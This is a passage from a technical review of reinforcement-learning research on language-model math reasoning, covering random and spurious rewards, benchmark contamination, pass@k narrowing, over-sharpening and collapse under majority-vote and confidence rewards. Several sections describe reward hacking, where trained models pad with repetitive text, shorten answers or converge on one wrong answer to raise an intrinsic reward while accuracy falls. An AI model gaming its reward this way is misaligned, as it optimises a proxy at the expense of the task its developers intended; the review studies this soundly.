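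The entropy-only run used a loss that rewarded *higher* entropy, the opposite of the confidence training in the previous section. It gained 27 points on MATH500 in 20 steps, but accuracy soon fell to zero because the model's output became random. Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct also gained 6 to 7 points within their first ten steps. An early gain in a confidence-reward run is therefore not in itself evidence of sharpening, since spreading probability out can also produce a quick gain.

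These runs may all have gotten the model to finish its answers. About 40% of the base model's MATH500 responses ended in repetitive text, and only 60% contained a boxed answer. One response to an equation repeated the question and then "Highlight" over and over. Rewarding format alone raised the score to about 65%. Higher entropy could plausibly help by breaking such loops, but Wang and colleagues did not test this and say only that they suspect a correction of format.

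In this case, correcting the format meant reaching more correct answers as well as putting them in a box. When a second language model judged whether a response contained the right answer anywhere, the base model scored 35.8%, almost the same as its automatic score, and the model at step 60 scored 70.6%. The base model had mostly failed to reach correct answers, whereas Qwen2.5-3B in the previous section already reached many of them but presented them wrongly.

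Gold rewards on one problem still beat the format reward by 7.4 points on MATH500 and 5.8 points on average. Some of this advantage appeared after the model had solved its only training problem. In the run on the sail problem, the average benchmark score rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. In the run on the geometry problem, it rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000.

Wang and colleagues attribute this continued learning to the entropy term, which kept the responses varied enough that some were occasionally wrong, making the advantages nonzero. When one response in eight is wrong, its advantage is −2.65 and that of each correct response is +0.38, so rare mistakes have large effects. Without the entropy term, the model improved little after step 150.

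Late in training, the model's working on the sail problem turned into a mix of correct calculation and multilingual nonsense, while its responses to test problems stayed readable and 74% of them were correct. Nonsense in the working can therefore also appear under a gold reward, which checks only the final answer.

Much of the benefit could also be had without changing the model. With the sail problem and the model's own solution to it in the prompt, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 51.0% to 75.4% on MATH500, compared with 79.2% after training on the problem. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 59.0% with the prompt and 72.8% with training. A single example can hardly have taught either model much mathematics, but training did bring out more of their ability than this prompt did.

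### Whether the models remembered the test

Another possible explanation is that the Qwen models had already seen the benchmark problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of MATH500 problems word for word, and its continuation contained the correct answer for 53.6%. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which is newer than the models, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

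One MATH500 problem begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given only these words, the related model Qwen2.5-7B supplied the rest of the question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and solved it correctly. The sentence has too many possible endings for the model to have guessed this one.

To remove the influence of memory, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions from random numbers and operations. They call the resulting dataset RandomCalculation. A five-step example is

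45² − (94/6) / ((76/4)/(19/5) − 35³) + 81²,

which is about 8586.0004. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on such problems, correct rewards steadily improved accuracy beyond what they had measured as the base model's limit. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged the model. They argue that if random rewards worked by drawing on mathematical ability in general, they should have worked here too.

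The audit is convincing evidence that the model had seen MATH500. The inference from RandomCalculation is less secure, because switching datasets removed the leaked text but also changed the kind of problem. If the model already uses its best method for arithmetic, random rewards have no better method to reinforce. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in familiar benchmark problems, which would not happen if it had memorised only the answers. It may instead have memorised types of problem and how to solve them. In that case, contamination and the code habit would describe much the same thing.

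Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall inside the model. They measured *perplexity*, which is low when a model gives a text high probability. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on incorrect rewards, the perplexity of its answers to MATH500 problems fell, while the perplexity of the full text rose. Both rose in Llama and OLMo. The team also copied the internal activity of individual layers from the trained model into the base model, to see which layers restored the correct answers. Layers 18 to 20 restored them well, and the effect dropped sharply at layer 21. By strengthening or weakening particular neurons in this region, the team could raise or lower performance on the contaminated benchmarks.

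These interventions show that the identified parts of the network affect the answers. It is less certain that those parts store memorised answers, because Yan and colleagues treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A question that the model learned to solve by switching to code would also count as leaked. On LiveMathBench, which they used as an uncontaminated control, accuracy rose slightly, and the same questions improved under correct, incorrect and random rewards. They attribute this gain to better formatting and existing ability, so even on their account recall does not explain all of the improvement.

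### Gains in other model families

Contamination would be a poor general explanation if random rewards also helped models that had not memorised the benchmark. Chen and colleagues report gains from random rewards for Llama and QwQ models, and conclude that neither contamination nor clipping can account for them. The QwQ result is weak evidence because Alibaba's Qwen team also made those models, and Yan and colleagues found the same signs of contamination in the team's later Qwen3-8B. The Llama result is more informative because Llama-3.1-8B could complete little of MATH500 from memory, but it conflicts with Shao and colleagues' finding that Llama models seldom benefit. Differences in the starting models may explain the conflict, since Chen and colleagues included distilled models, which learn from another model's output.

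They also deny that lower entropy improves accuracy by itself. In their account, clipping makes the policy more deterministic, but whether this improves accuracy depends on other factors, including how well the reward happens to align with good responses. This agrees with the previous section, where training for low entropy improved some models and harmed others, and with the brief gains Wang and colleagues got by raising entropy.

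Some researchers doubt that there is a general effect to explain. According to Chen and colleagues, a 2025 paper by Oertell and others found that random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse. Oertell's group attributes the published gains to details of the algorithms and flaws in evaluation. This is a reasonable worry for any single run, because Shao and colleagues' runs without clipping varied widely and placeholder text greatly affected the starting score.

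*Checking the Checkers* (2026), an October review of research on imperfect rewards, still treats the question as open, with clipping, contamination and the strength of the base model as the competing explanations. According to the review, the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models, but agree that benchmarks older than the model can make any reward look useful.

### Random rewards as a control

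Random rewards are useful as a control, even though it is still disputed how they produce gains. The version of *Spurious Rewards* published at ICML in 2026 recommends this use. If a new reward does no better than a random one with the same model, prompt and benchmark, its gain is not evidence that the reward contains useful information.

In Shao and colleagues' experiment, the majority-vote and gold rewards beat the random reward by 5.7 and 7.7 points. These differences are a better guide to the value of the votes and labels than the full gains of 27.1 and 29.1 points, but they may understate it, because a random reward can fix the same bad habits that an informative reward would have fixed. On RandomCalculation, where there was apparently no easy habit to fix, nearly all the improvement came from correct labels.

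These results leave the cause of the early gains from confidence rewards unclear. The gains may come from the link between confidence and correctness, as the sharpening account requires, or from a change in method or format that almost any reward would have produced. The results do not show that reinforcement learning can only bring out what a model already knows, since correct labels worked better than random ones wherever the benchmark was new.

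These experiments provide much less evidence about collapse than about gains. A reward decided by a fair coin flip averages ½ under every policy, so no change in the model, including reward hacking, can raise the expected reward. In Shao and colleagues' runs with random rewards, accuracy rose and stayed high, although the runs lasted only a few hundred steps. The models' different responses to random rewards do not favour either account of collapse, because reward hacking also depends on what the base model can already do. *Checking the Checkers* cites a case in which Llama-3.1-8B resisted reward hacking even after researchers primed it, while Qwen models of similar size did not.

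## Whether training goes beyond the answers the model favoured

If training only concentrates probability on answers the model already favours, the model should become more reliable on problems it usually solves and stop solving those it only occasionally got right. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves one with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.05. Its pass@1 is 0.325. In 64 attempts it almost certainly solves the easier problem, and it solves the harder one with probability 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or 0.96, so its pass@64 is about 0.98. If training sharpens the model completely, and its most probable answer to the harder problem is wrong, it will always solve the easier problem and never the harder one. Its pass@1 then rises to 0.5, and its pass@64 falls to 0.5.

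A majority vote over many samples from the base model would also score 0.5, because it picks the same two favourites. So if sharpening leaves the favourites fixed, pass@k should fall when k is large, and accuracy on single samples should never exceed the base model's maj@k. Experiments broadly support the prediction about pass@k, but some results contradict the one about maj@k.

### Fewer problems solved in many attempts

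Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported the best-known measurements of pass@k in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with versions that other groups had trained on gold rewards. The models were Qwen2.5, at 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B. On all six mathematics benchmarks, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128 than its trained version. Programming and visual reasoning showed the same pattern.

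In their own training run on 2,000 competition problems, pass@1 on those problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell steadily. Accuracy on individual problems also moved towards 0% or 100%. Compared with its base model, a trained model had more Minerva problems that it solved nearly every time, but also more that it failed on every attempt.

A model can reach a correct answer by luck in 256 attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind rare successes. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 problems with an accuracy above zero but below 5%, and for 24 of them at least one solution was valid. The trained model's lower entropy does not fully explain its narrower coverage. When Yue and colleagues raised its sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. A model distilled from a stronger one beat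 its base model at every k, so pass@k can detect when training expands the range of problems a model can solve.

They conclude that the base model sets the limit on what a trained model can do. The data don't support a conclusion this strong. A model that solves a problem with probability 0.3% will fail all 256 attempts 46% of the time, so pass@256 can't separate a rare ability from a missing one. They also found that the base model assigns high probability to the trained model's solutions, but this analysis covered only two AIME problems.

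All of these models were trained on gold rewards, so applying the result to intrinsic rewards is an inference. In theory, the narrowing should be worse without labels. Under gold rewards, the optimal policy raises the probability of every correct response to a problem by the same factor, so an exact update cannot lower pass@k on any problem. An exact update under majority voting lowers pass@k on every problem where the most probable answer is wrong and the correct answer has nonzero probability.

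Direct measurements after training without labels are scarce. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) reports some for Qwen3-4B-Base, trained with the majority-vote reward on 14,000 competition problems.

| Test | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@16 before | pass@16 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 10.4% | 10.8% | 35.5% | 14.9% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.8% | 3.3% | 31.6% | 17.6% |
| AMC | 39.0% | 42.2% | 73.3% | 60.0% |

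On AIME 2024, the model's pass@16 fell by more than half, while its pass@1 barely rose. This is the narrowing expected from sharpening, with little of the expected gain in pass@1. But pass@1 on AIME 2025 fell by more than half, so the run may already have begun to collapse. The paper describes a late stage in such runs when the votes agree strongly on wrong answers to hard problems.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) tracked how many different answers Qwen3-1.7B-Base gave to each problem. The number dropped sharply under majority voting but stayed much higher under gold rewards. A modified label-free method, which uses graded rewards and hides part of the response from the update, kept the number close to that of the gold-reward run. Whether training without labels causes this loss of variety therefore depends on how the method uses the model's votes.

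Early in training, majority voting may cause no more loss than gold rewards. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with each kind of reward and tested it on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. After ten steps, pass@64 averaged 86.2% with majority voting and 85.5% with gold rewards.

Pass@k can also stay the same when a model's solutions become less varied, because a problem counts as solved however many different solutions the model can write. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (Rath, 2026) compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate its own correct solutions. The GRPO model's correct solutions varied 15% less in wording, but neither model consistently scored higher on pass@8 or pass@32 on GSM8K.

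### Over-sharpening under gold rewards

If exact updates with gold rewards never reduce pass@k, then some other feature of real training must cause the drop. *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to small samples and shared parameters. The paper groups responses into *modes*, or ways of answering. It calls training *moderate sharpening* if no correct mode loses probability, and *over-sharpening* if at least one does.

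Suppose a model solves a problem by method A with probability 0.5 and by method B with probability 0.1, and otherwise gets it wrong. Four samples contain three uses of A and one wrong answer. B is missing, which happens 66% of the time with four samples. Fan and colleagues approximate the policy that such a batch favours as

π̂(o) = π_ref(o) · e^(N_o · A(o)/(βG)) / Z′,

where N_o is how often mode o appears among the G samples, A(o) is its advantage and Z′ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 1, method A rises from 0.50 to 0.68 and the wrong answers fall from 0.40 to 0.23. Method B gets no push in either direction, but rescaling lowers it from 0.10 to 0.09. The model becomes more accurate and slightly less able to use B. Repeated over many batches, B may become too rare to appear in any sample, and then no reward can restore it.

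With the exact optimum and the same β, B would instead rise to 0.15. The approximation does not approach this optimum as the sample grows, because it multiplies each advantage by how often the mode occurs. Even with unlimited samples, B would fall slightly, to 0.098. Part of the suppression in this theory therefore comes from this weighting, which favours common modes however large the sample is.

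Fan and colleagues found the same thing in a small experiment. They trained a simple classifier on descriptions of Persian cats and rewarded both "cat" and "Persian" as correct. In every setting, the classifier ended up giving only one of the two labels, and which one depended on random early samples. Larger groups delayed this but did not prevent it. The classifier also became worse at recognising Siamese cats, which it never saw in training, and declined faster when the two breeds' descriptions were more similar.

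Over-sharpening is common under gold rewards but apparently avoidable. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), models trained with GRPO and with a simpler algorithm had lower pass@k than the base model at high k on two benchmarks of intermediate difficulty. Another method, BBG, improved pass@1 and matched or exceeded the base model's pass@256 on both benchmarks. Fan and colleagues also improved pass@8 by giving correct responses more weight on harder problems.

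### Choices that sharpening does not reproduce

Sharpening might explain a trained model's loss of variety but not its higher accuracy. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested this with Qwen3-4B-Base, whose accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3% after training with gold rewards. They tried to reproduce the gain by changing how the base model generates text, without changing its parameters.

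They tested sharpening with power sampling, which aims to draw responses from the base model's distribution raised to the fourth power. On MATH-500 it raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% for the trained model. On AIME it did not consistently beat greedy decoding, scoring 9.6% against 16.7% on the 2024 exam and 13.8% against 13.3% on the 2025 exam.

They next ran both models side by side and compared their most probable tokens. They used the trained model's token where the two differed, at about 4% of positions, and let the base model generate the rest.

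| Change to the base model | Accuracy on AIME | Share of the training gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0% |
| Start every response with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Start with "Alright", then use the base model's top token where the models differ | 14.7% | 51% |
| Use the trained model's top token where the models differ | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Replace the base model with the trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

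Every response from the combined system began with "Alright", so the last two rows before the trained model differ only in whose choices they use after that word. The trained model's choices added another 3.7 points. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, to imitate the trained model's checking, cut accuracy to 4.5%, so the benefit evidently depends on using the right token in the right place.

These choices alone do not refute sharpening, because sharpening over whole responses can change the most probable next token, as in the earlier example of openings A and B. Power sampling is a more direct test because it targets whole responses, but the sampler had trouble with long ones. The share of AIME responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. The failure may therefore be partly due to the sampler rather than the target distribution.

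The combined system also kept more variety than the trained model. With 256 attempts it solved 67.5% of the problems, while the base and trained models solved 61.6% and 61.4%. Accuracy can therefore rise without coverage narrowing. Because the system consults both models at every token, its results do not show that the trained model has found solutions the base model could not reach, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim that it has. As in Yue et al., the training used correct answers.

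### Scores above the base model's own vote

A direct test of training without labels is whether the trained model can beat the base model's majority vote, and He et al. report that it can. After TTRL on AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 68.1% on single samples, while the base model scored 50.8% with 1,024 votes per problem. More votes would hardly have helped, since the base model already scored 49.9% with 64. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose to 48.9%, compared with 37.3% for its base model's majority vote.

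Problems on which the base model's vote was right can contribute at most 50.8 points to the trained model's score. At least 17.3 points must therefore come from problems on which the vote was wrong, so training changed some of the answers the model favoured.

The figures may not be for AIME 2024 alone, although the paper says they are. The base model's maj@2 is 33.2%, and maj@2 should be close to single-sample accuracy because two different answers tie. Zuo and colleagues measured 12.9% for this model on AIME 2024 before training and 40.2% afterwards. Their averages over AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500 were 35.3% and 65.0%, which are much closer to the reported scores. If the table contains such averages, the comparison still counts against the idea that the model's favoured answers stay fixed, as long as both scores cover the same problems.

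The effect also appears on MATH-500. According to Wilson and colleagues, TTRL raised the same model's maj@64 from 66.4% to 85.2%, and single samples after training were more accurate than the original majority vote. Since Qwen models had already been trained on MATH-500 problems, some of the newly favoured answers may be memorised ones that the model began to produce after TTRL changed how it responds.

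He et al. then tested whether training improved answers to problems outside the training set. They chose six MATH500 problems on which the most confident sample was usually wrong and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each separately, for 100 passes. Each run increased the model's confidence in its wrong answers to the training problem. Yet on two other problems, greedy decoding gave correct answers after training where it had given wrong ones before.

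The two test problems were easy to correct. Training had corrected both in the earlier experiment with 25 problems, and the model already rated a correct solution to each highly, so a general increase in sharpness could have been enough to correct them. The experiment also had no run with random rewards, so it doesn't show that the confidence signal mattered.

In a larger version, they trained the model on 32 problems chosen because the base model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of 64 votes. During training, the votes matched the correct answer on only one or two problems at a few early steps, and on none after step 100. Scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still rose. Shao et al. found similar gains from rewarding wrong answers, and the possible explanations are the same, including better formatting and a change of method.

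The theorem for a single prompt cannot explain any of these transfers. Any explanation of them has to include the parameters that all prompts share.

### The batch as the unit of training

Wilson and colleagues argue that the effect of a wrong pseudo-label should be judged over the whole batch. Each prompt contributes a gradient, a direction in which to move the model's parameters, and training adds these gradients together before making an update. A wrong pseudo-label changes one term in the sum, so it matters only as far as it changes the total.

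Training on a prompt has little influence on the model's answer to that prompt compared with training on the rest of the batch. When Wilson and colleagues updated Qwen3-1.7B-Base slightly on one prompt, its output on that prompt changed less than twice as much as when they updated it on a different prompt. In a batch of 64 or more, the other prompts together have far more effect on the answer than the prompt itself. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of the prompts used in the analysis. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the full majority-vote update still moved the model towards the correct answer on 82% of those prompts.

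To compare the two rewards, they split the majority-vote update into a part along the gold update and a part at right angles to it:

G_vote = (1 − s) · G_gold + E.

The number s is the *shrinkage*, the fraction of the gold update that voting fails to deliver. The length of E divided by the length of G_gold is the *misdirection*, R. Shrinkage acts like a lower learning rate, while misdirection sends the model somewhere else. The cosine of the angle between the updates, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, is

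(1 − s) / √((1 − s)² + R²).

For Qwen3-4B-Base, the cosine was 0.927 before training, fell to 0.810 at step 10, and rose to 0.972 by step 20. The step 20 value follows from a shrinkage of 0.02 and a misdirection of 0.24, and corresponds to an angle of about 14 degrees. Wilson and colleagues could not explain the drop at step 10, where two gold updates computed from different prompts also agreed unusually poorly.

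### Why wrong labels can cancel

Misdirection shrinks in large batches if the errors point in unrelated directions. Suppose every prompt's gold gradient contains a common part of length 1, and 30% of prompts have a wrong label that adds an error of length 5. In a batch of 16, the common parts add up to a signal of length 16. The roughly five errors add up like the steps of a random walk, so their total length is about 5 × √4.8, or 11, and the ratio of error to signal is 0.68. In a batch of 256, the signal has length 256 and the errors total about 44, so the ratio falls to 0.17.

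Now suppose each error also has a part of length 1 in a direction that all the errors share. In the batch of 256, these parts add up to 77, or 0.30 times the signal. The ratio is the same in a batch of 16, and a larger batch will not reduce it.

The general formula is

R² = ε · (ℓₑ²/ℓ_g²) · (1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g),

where B is the number of prompts, ε is the fraction with wrong labels, ℓₑ and ℓ_g are the typical lengths of the errors and gold gradients, and ρₑ and ρ_g measure how well the errors and the gold gradients align with one another. If ρₑ is zero, R approaches zero as B grows, however many labels are wrong.

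In Qwen3-4B-Base, the average alignment between gold gradients was 0.022 on prompts with a correct majority and 0.007 on the rest. For errors, the averages were 0.0004 and 0.0002, about what a random reward produced. The part that the gold gradients had in common began to outweigh the rest at around 37 to 50 prompts, well below the 256 in each training batch.

Even two gold updates differ if they come from different prompts, so a raw cosine understates how well the rewards agree. Wilson and colleagues divided the prompts into halves and corrected for this noise:

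corrected cosine = X / √(YZ).

Here X compares the vote update on one half with the gold update on the other, Y compares the gold updates on the two halves, and Z compares the vote updates on the two halves. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, X, Y and Z were 0.360, 0.371 and 0.352, which gives a corrected cosine of about 1.00. The estimates for all five models (three Qwen and two Llama) were between 0.997 and 1.013. An estimate can exceed 1 even though a true cosine cannot. The uncertainty was larger for the Llama models, where the true value could be as low as 0.92.

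The main comparison leaves out prompts on which all responses were right or all were wrong, because they produce no gold gradient. For Qwen3-4B-Base, this removed 92 of 256 prompts. Majority voting can still have an effect on these prompts, for instance by choosing between several wrong answers. When Wilson and colleagues put them back, the corrected cosine stayed near 1, at 0.985, but misdirection in the batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75. Such prompts may add mostly noise in one update, but the comparison is weak evidence about their effect over hundreds of updates.

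### Random mistakes and shared mistakes

The theory predicts that the pattern of wrong labels matters more than their number. To test this, Wilson and colleagues reversed some of the gold rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. In one version they reversed rewards at random. In the other they reversed those of the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones, so every prompt had the same kind of error.

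| Reward | Responses with the wrong reward | Corrected cosine with gold |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Gold, 10% reversed at random | 9.8% | 1.003 |
| Gold, 20% reversed at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Gold, 30% reversed at random | 30.8% | 1.036 |
| Gold, 10% reversed by length | 9.7% | 0.773 |
| Gold, 20% reversed by length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Gold, 30% reversed by length | 31.4% | −0.129 |

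Random reversals only shrink the expected update. If each reward has a probability ε of being reversed, its expected value is (1 − 2ε)r + ε. Subtracting the group's average removes the constant ε, so reversing 20% of rewards leaves 60% of the gold update, in the same direction. Reversing rewards by response length adds a consistent preference for shorter responses, which turns the update away from the gold direction when 30% of rewards are reversed.

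This part of the argument does not fully apply to confidence rewards. Self-certainty favours the same kind of response on every prompt, so its errors can push the update in a shared direction. After a correction for response length, the cosine similarity between its update and the gold update was 0.94 to 0.97 on the Qwen models, but only 0.76 and 0.79 on the two Llama models. Without that correction, it was 0.54 on Qwen2.5-7B.

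### Repaired majorities, and what gold rewards add

To test whether majority-vote training could correct mistakes over a full run rather than in a single update, Wilson and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-4B-Base on about 29,000 problems. They tested the model on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, nearly all of which were absent from the training set. The base model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 training steps, the majority answer was right on 13 of these (20%). Random variation between two sets of samples from the trained model would have turned about 7% of wrong majority answers into right ones. Only 3 of the 68 majority answers that were right at first became wrong.

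These repairs must have come from training on other problems, so they are better evidence than He et al.'s two test problems. However, the model could have made them without learning new mathematics. At the start, a third of its responses to the training problems had no readable answer and were not counted in the vote. If the model generally got better at finishing its answers, a different answer could win. Memory of MATH-500 could also have helped.

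Gold rewards still produced a better model than majority-vote training. On all of MATH-500, 20 steps of majority-vote training raised maj@64 from 74.7% to 77.2%, while gold rewards raised it to 84.5%. If misdirection from small batches caused the difference, larger batches should reduce it, but doubling the batch to 512 prompts did not close the gap at step 10.

Small errors that accumulate from step to step could explain part of the gap. Between steps 3 and 11, the majority-vote errors at different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, compared with 0.40 for gold gradients and 0.001 for a random reward. The errors tended slightly to point the same way, so their sum grew slightly faster than a random walk. Nine steps are too few to tell whether this drift eventually dominates.

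The evidence from full training runs has other limits. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice with each reward, and the main runs lasted 26 steps. They did not analyse the phase after step 15, when the entropy of the model trained on votes rose sharply. Their results explain why wrong votes can be harmless early on, but the collapses described in earlier sections mostly came later, sometimes after hundreds of steps.

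### When all problems drift together

Shared parameters can also spread a mistake. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, studies a simplified model in which each of N problems has two possible answers, + and −. The log-odds of + on problem i are

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv,

where uᵢ belongs to that problem alone, v affects all of them, and λ is the strength of the shared effect. In a language model, v might be a general preference for a certain number.

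Suppose half the problems lean towards + and half towards −. Their votes push v in opposite directions and cancel, so the model should sharpen towards the answer it already favours on each problem. But a chance imbalance can tip v slightly towards +. Problems that lean towards + then push v more strongly towards +, while the others push it less strongly towards −. With three votes per problem, the imbalance grows while the answer probabilities are between 0.21 and 0.79, and shrinks once they move outside that range.

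The outcome depends on which happens sooner. Each uᵢ gets only 1/N of the training signal, so individual problems settle more slowly in a larger training set. The shared parameter v gets a signal from all of them, and the imbalance grows at a rate proportional to λ², whatever the value of N. Collapse to a single answer occurs above a critical number of problems,

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² · ln[F*/F(a)]),

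where δ is the size of the initial imbalance, a is the initial size of the log-odds, and F(a) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1) is the average push from a problem whose favourite has probability p. F* is the largest value that F can take, about 0.096.

In Ding's simulations, collapse began when λ² · N · ln[F*/F(a)] reached about 2.6. If each problem's favoured answer starts at a probability of 0.62, this happens at about 500 problems when λ is 0.1 and about 130 when λ is 0.2. Above the threshold, all problems end with the same answer and the majority-vote reward reaches 1.

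Ding also trained a small Transformer on its own votes. Removing the shared direction from its output prevented collapse, and putting it back caused collapse. This is good evidence that the mechanism can operate in a neural network. It is less useful for forecasting, because predictions from the network's initial state were no more accurate than always predicting collapse. Full-sized language models also have far more than one shared direction.

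The two papers are compatible. Wilson et al. found that errors had almost no common direction in the first 20 steps, and in Ding's model the common direction also begins as a tiny imbalance. An early measurement could therefore detect no common direction in the errors of a run that later collapses.

### How much of the gain is still sharpening

In ordinary batches, training on other problems can change the model's favourite answer to a problem from wrong to right. The strict form of the sharpening account, in which the model's favourite answer to every problem stays the same, is therefore false in general. It still describes training on a single prompt under a stable majority vote.

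Most of the improvement from majority-vote training nevertheless looks like sharpening. On MATH-500, Wilson and colleagues found that 20 steps of this training raised single-sample accuracy by 23.7 points, but raised the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 samples (maj@64) by only 2.6. Training with gold rewards raised them by 26.2 and 9.9 points, so majority-vote training achieved about 90% of the first gain but only about a quarter of the second. It mostly taught the model to give in one attempt the answer it would previously have reached by voting.

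A broader version of the sharpening account can include the rest. In this version, training strengthens any habit that raises agreement across many prompts, such as a method or a way of finishing an answer, and this can change which answer the model favours for each problem. The base model already used some of these habits before training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, already wrote code. Strengthening such habits can produce correct answers that were previously rare.

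If training can change which answers the model favours, the base model's vote no longer sets a minimum for accuracy on the training problems, and even a fall to zero is consistent with this broader version of the account. But we cannot use it to predict which answers will become the new favourites unless we identify the shared habit that training strengthens. A habit of writing out every step and a habit of answering 1 can both raise agreement.

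## What collapsed models produce, and which account predicts it

If training only concentrates probability on each problem's majority answer, accuracy on the training problems ends at the base model's majority accuracy. For example, if 45 of 100 majority answers are correct, accuracy ends at 45%. If it instead ends at 5%, the majority answer must have changed from right to wrong on at least 40 problems. This violates the first assumption of He and colleagues' convergence theorem, which is that the majority answer never changes.

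### Reading the test from the rewards

He and colleagues record two quantities during training that make this test practical. *Label accuracy* is the share of problems whose majority answer is correct. *Reward accuracy* is the share of responses that get the same score from the majority-vote reward and the gold reward.

When the majority is right, the two rewards agree on every response. When it is wrong, they disagree on the responses that give the majority answer and on those that give the correct answer. They agree on the rest, which score zero either way. So

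reward accuracy = L + (1 − L) · (average of 1 − m − c over problems with a wrong majority),

where L is the label accuracy, m is the share of responses with the majority answer and c is the share with the correct one.

In the table, the base model gives its majority answer 60% of the time on the 45 problems where that answer is right. On the other 55, it gives the wrong majority answer 40% of the time and the correct answer 20%. The last column assumes that the repeated answer happens to be correct for one of the 100 problems.

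| Measure | Base model | Sharpened, same majorities | One answer to every problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 38% | 45% | 1% |
| Label accuracy | 45% | 45% | 1% |
| Reward accuracy | 67% | 45% | 1% |
| Average majority-vote reward | 0.49 | 1 | 1 |

Sharpening lowers reward accuracy from 67% to 45% even as the model improves, so a fall in reward accuracy is not by itself a sign of trouble. But reward accuracy cannot be lower than label accuracy, so if reward accuracy drops below 1%, fewer than 1% of the majority answers are correct.

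The test is useless when the base model's majority answers are nearly all wrong, because sharpening then also predicts an accuracy near zero. In a study of the reliability of majority votes, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 2025 AIME, where almost none of its pseudo-labels were correct at any point. The share of responses with the most common answer rose towards 100% and accuracy fell to zero, a collapse that amplified error is enough to explain.

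### Collapse in seven models

In their main run, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the majority-vote reward on DAPO, the collection of competition problems that Shafayat and colleagues also used. They sampled eight responses per problem and applied no KL penalty. At first the model matched or slightly outperformed one trained with gold rewards on three competition benchmarks. Later the majority-vote reward kept rising while reward accuracy and benchmark accuracy fell.

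The size of the drop in reward accuracy matters more than whether it drops. He and colleagues compared seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, defining the *collapse step* as the point where reward accuracy drops below 1%. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, all seven models reached this point, between steps 14 and 195.

If training had left the base models' majority answers unchanged, this result would require those answers to have been wrong on more than 99% of the problems. That is hard to believe of the stronger models, since even the small Qwen3-1.7B-Base solves about a quarter of the problems in one AMC set on a single attempt. Training must therefore have turned correct majority answers into wrong ones in most of these runs.

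He and colleagues nevertheless base the collapse step, which they treat as the point where amplification turns from helpful to harmful, on their theorem. The theorem concerns repeated updates on one problem, but these runs collapsed before the models had seen any problem twice. Training on other problems must have changed each model's answers to new ones.

The evidence for stable majorities comes from much gentler conditions, the four single-problem runs of 50 steps with 1,024 votes per step. He and colleagues later remark in their appendix that the majority never changed in 200 iterations, which may be the total for the four runs. This evidence doesn't cover a run on thousands of problems with eight votes each.

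### Each reward fails in its own way

He et al. also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five different intrinsic rewards, tuning the settings separately for each. With majority voting and self-certainty, the decline was slow and label accuracy stayed highest over one pass through the data. For certainty rewards, label accuracy is the accuracy of the most confident response to each problem. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses shorter and shorter. Rewards based on token entropy and averaged log-probability both led to repetitive text.

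The formulas explain these differences. If a model adds 300 repeated tokens, each with probability 0.99 and entropy of about 0.06, to a 100-token response with an average entropy of 0.40, the average entropy drops to about 0.14. A reward for low average entropy therefore favours the padding, although the solution is the same. The probability of the whole response shrinks to a twentieth of its former value, so a reward based on this probability favours leaving out the padding and any working the model can omit.

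He et al. suggest that averaging the log-probability over response length would probably remove the bias towards short responses. One of their five rewards does this, but it is one of the two that led to repetition.

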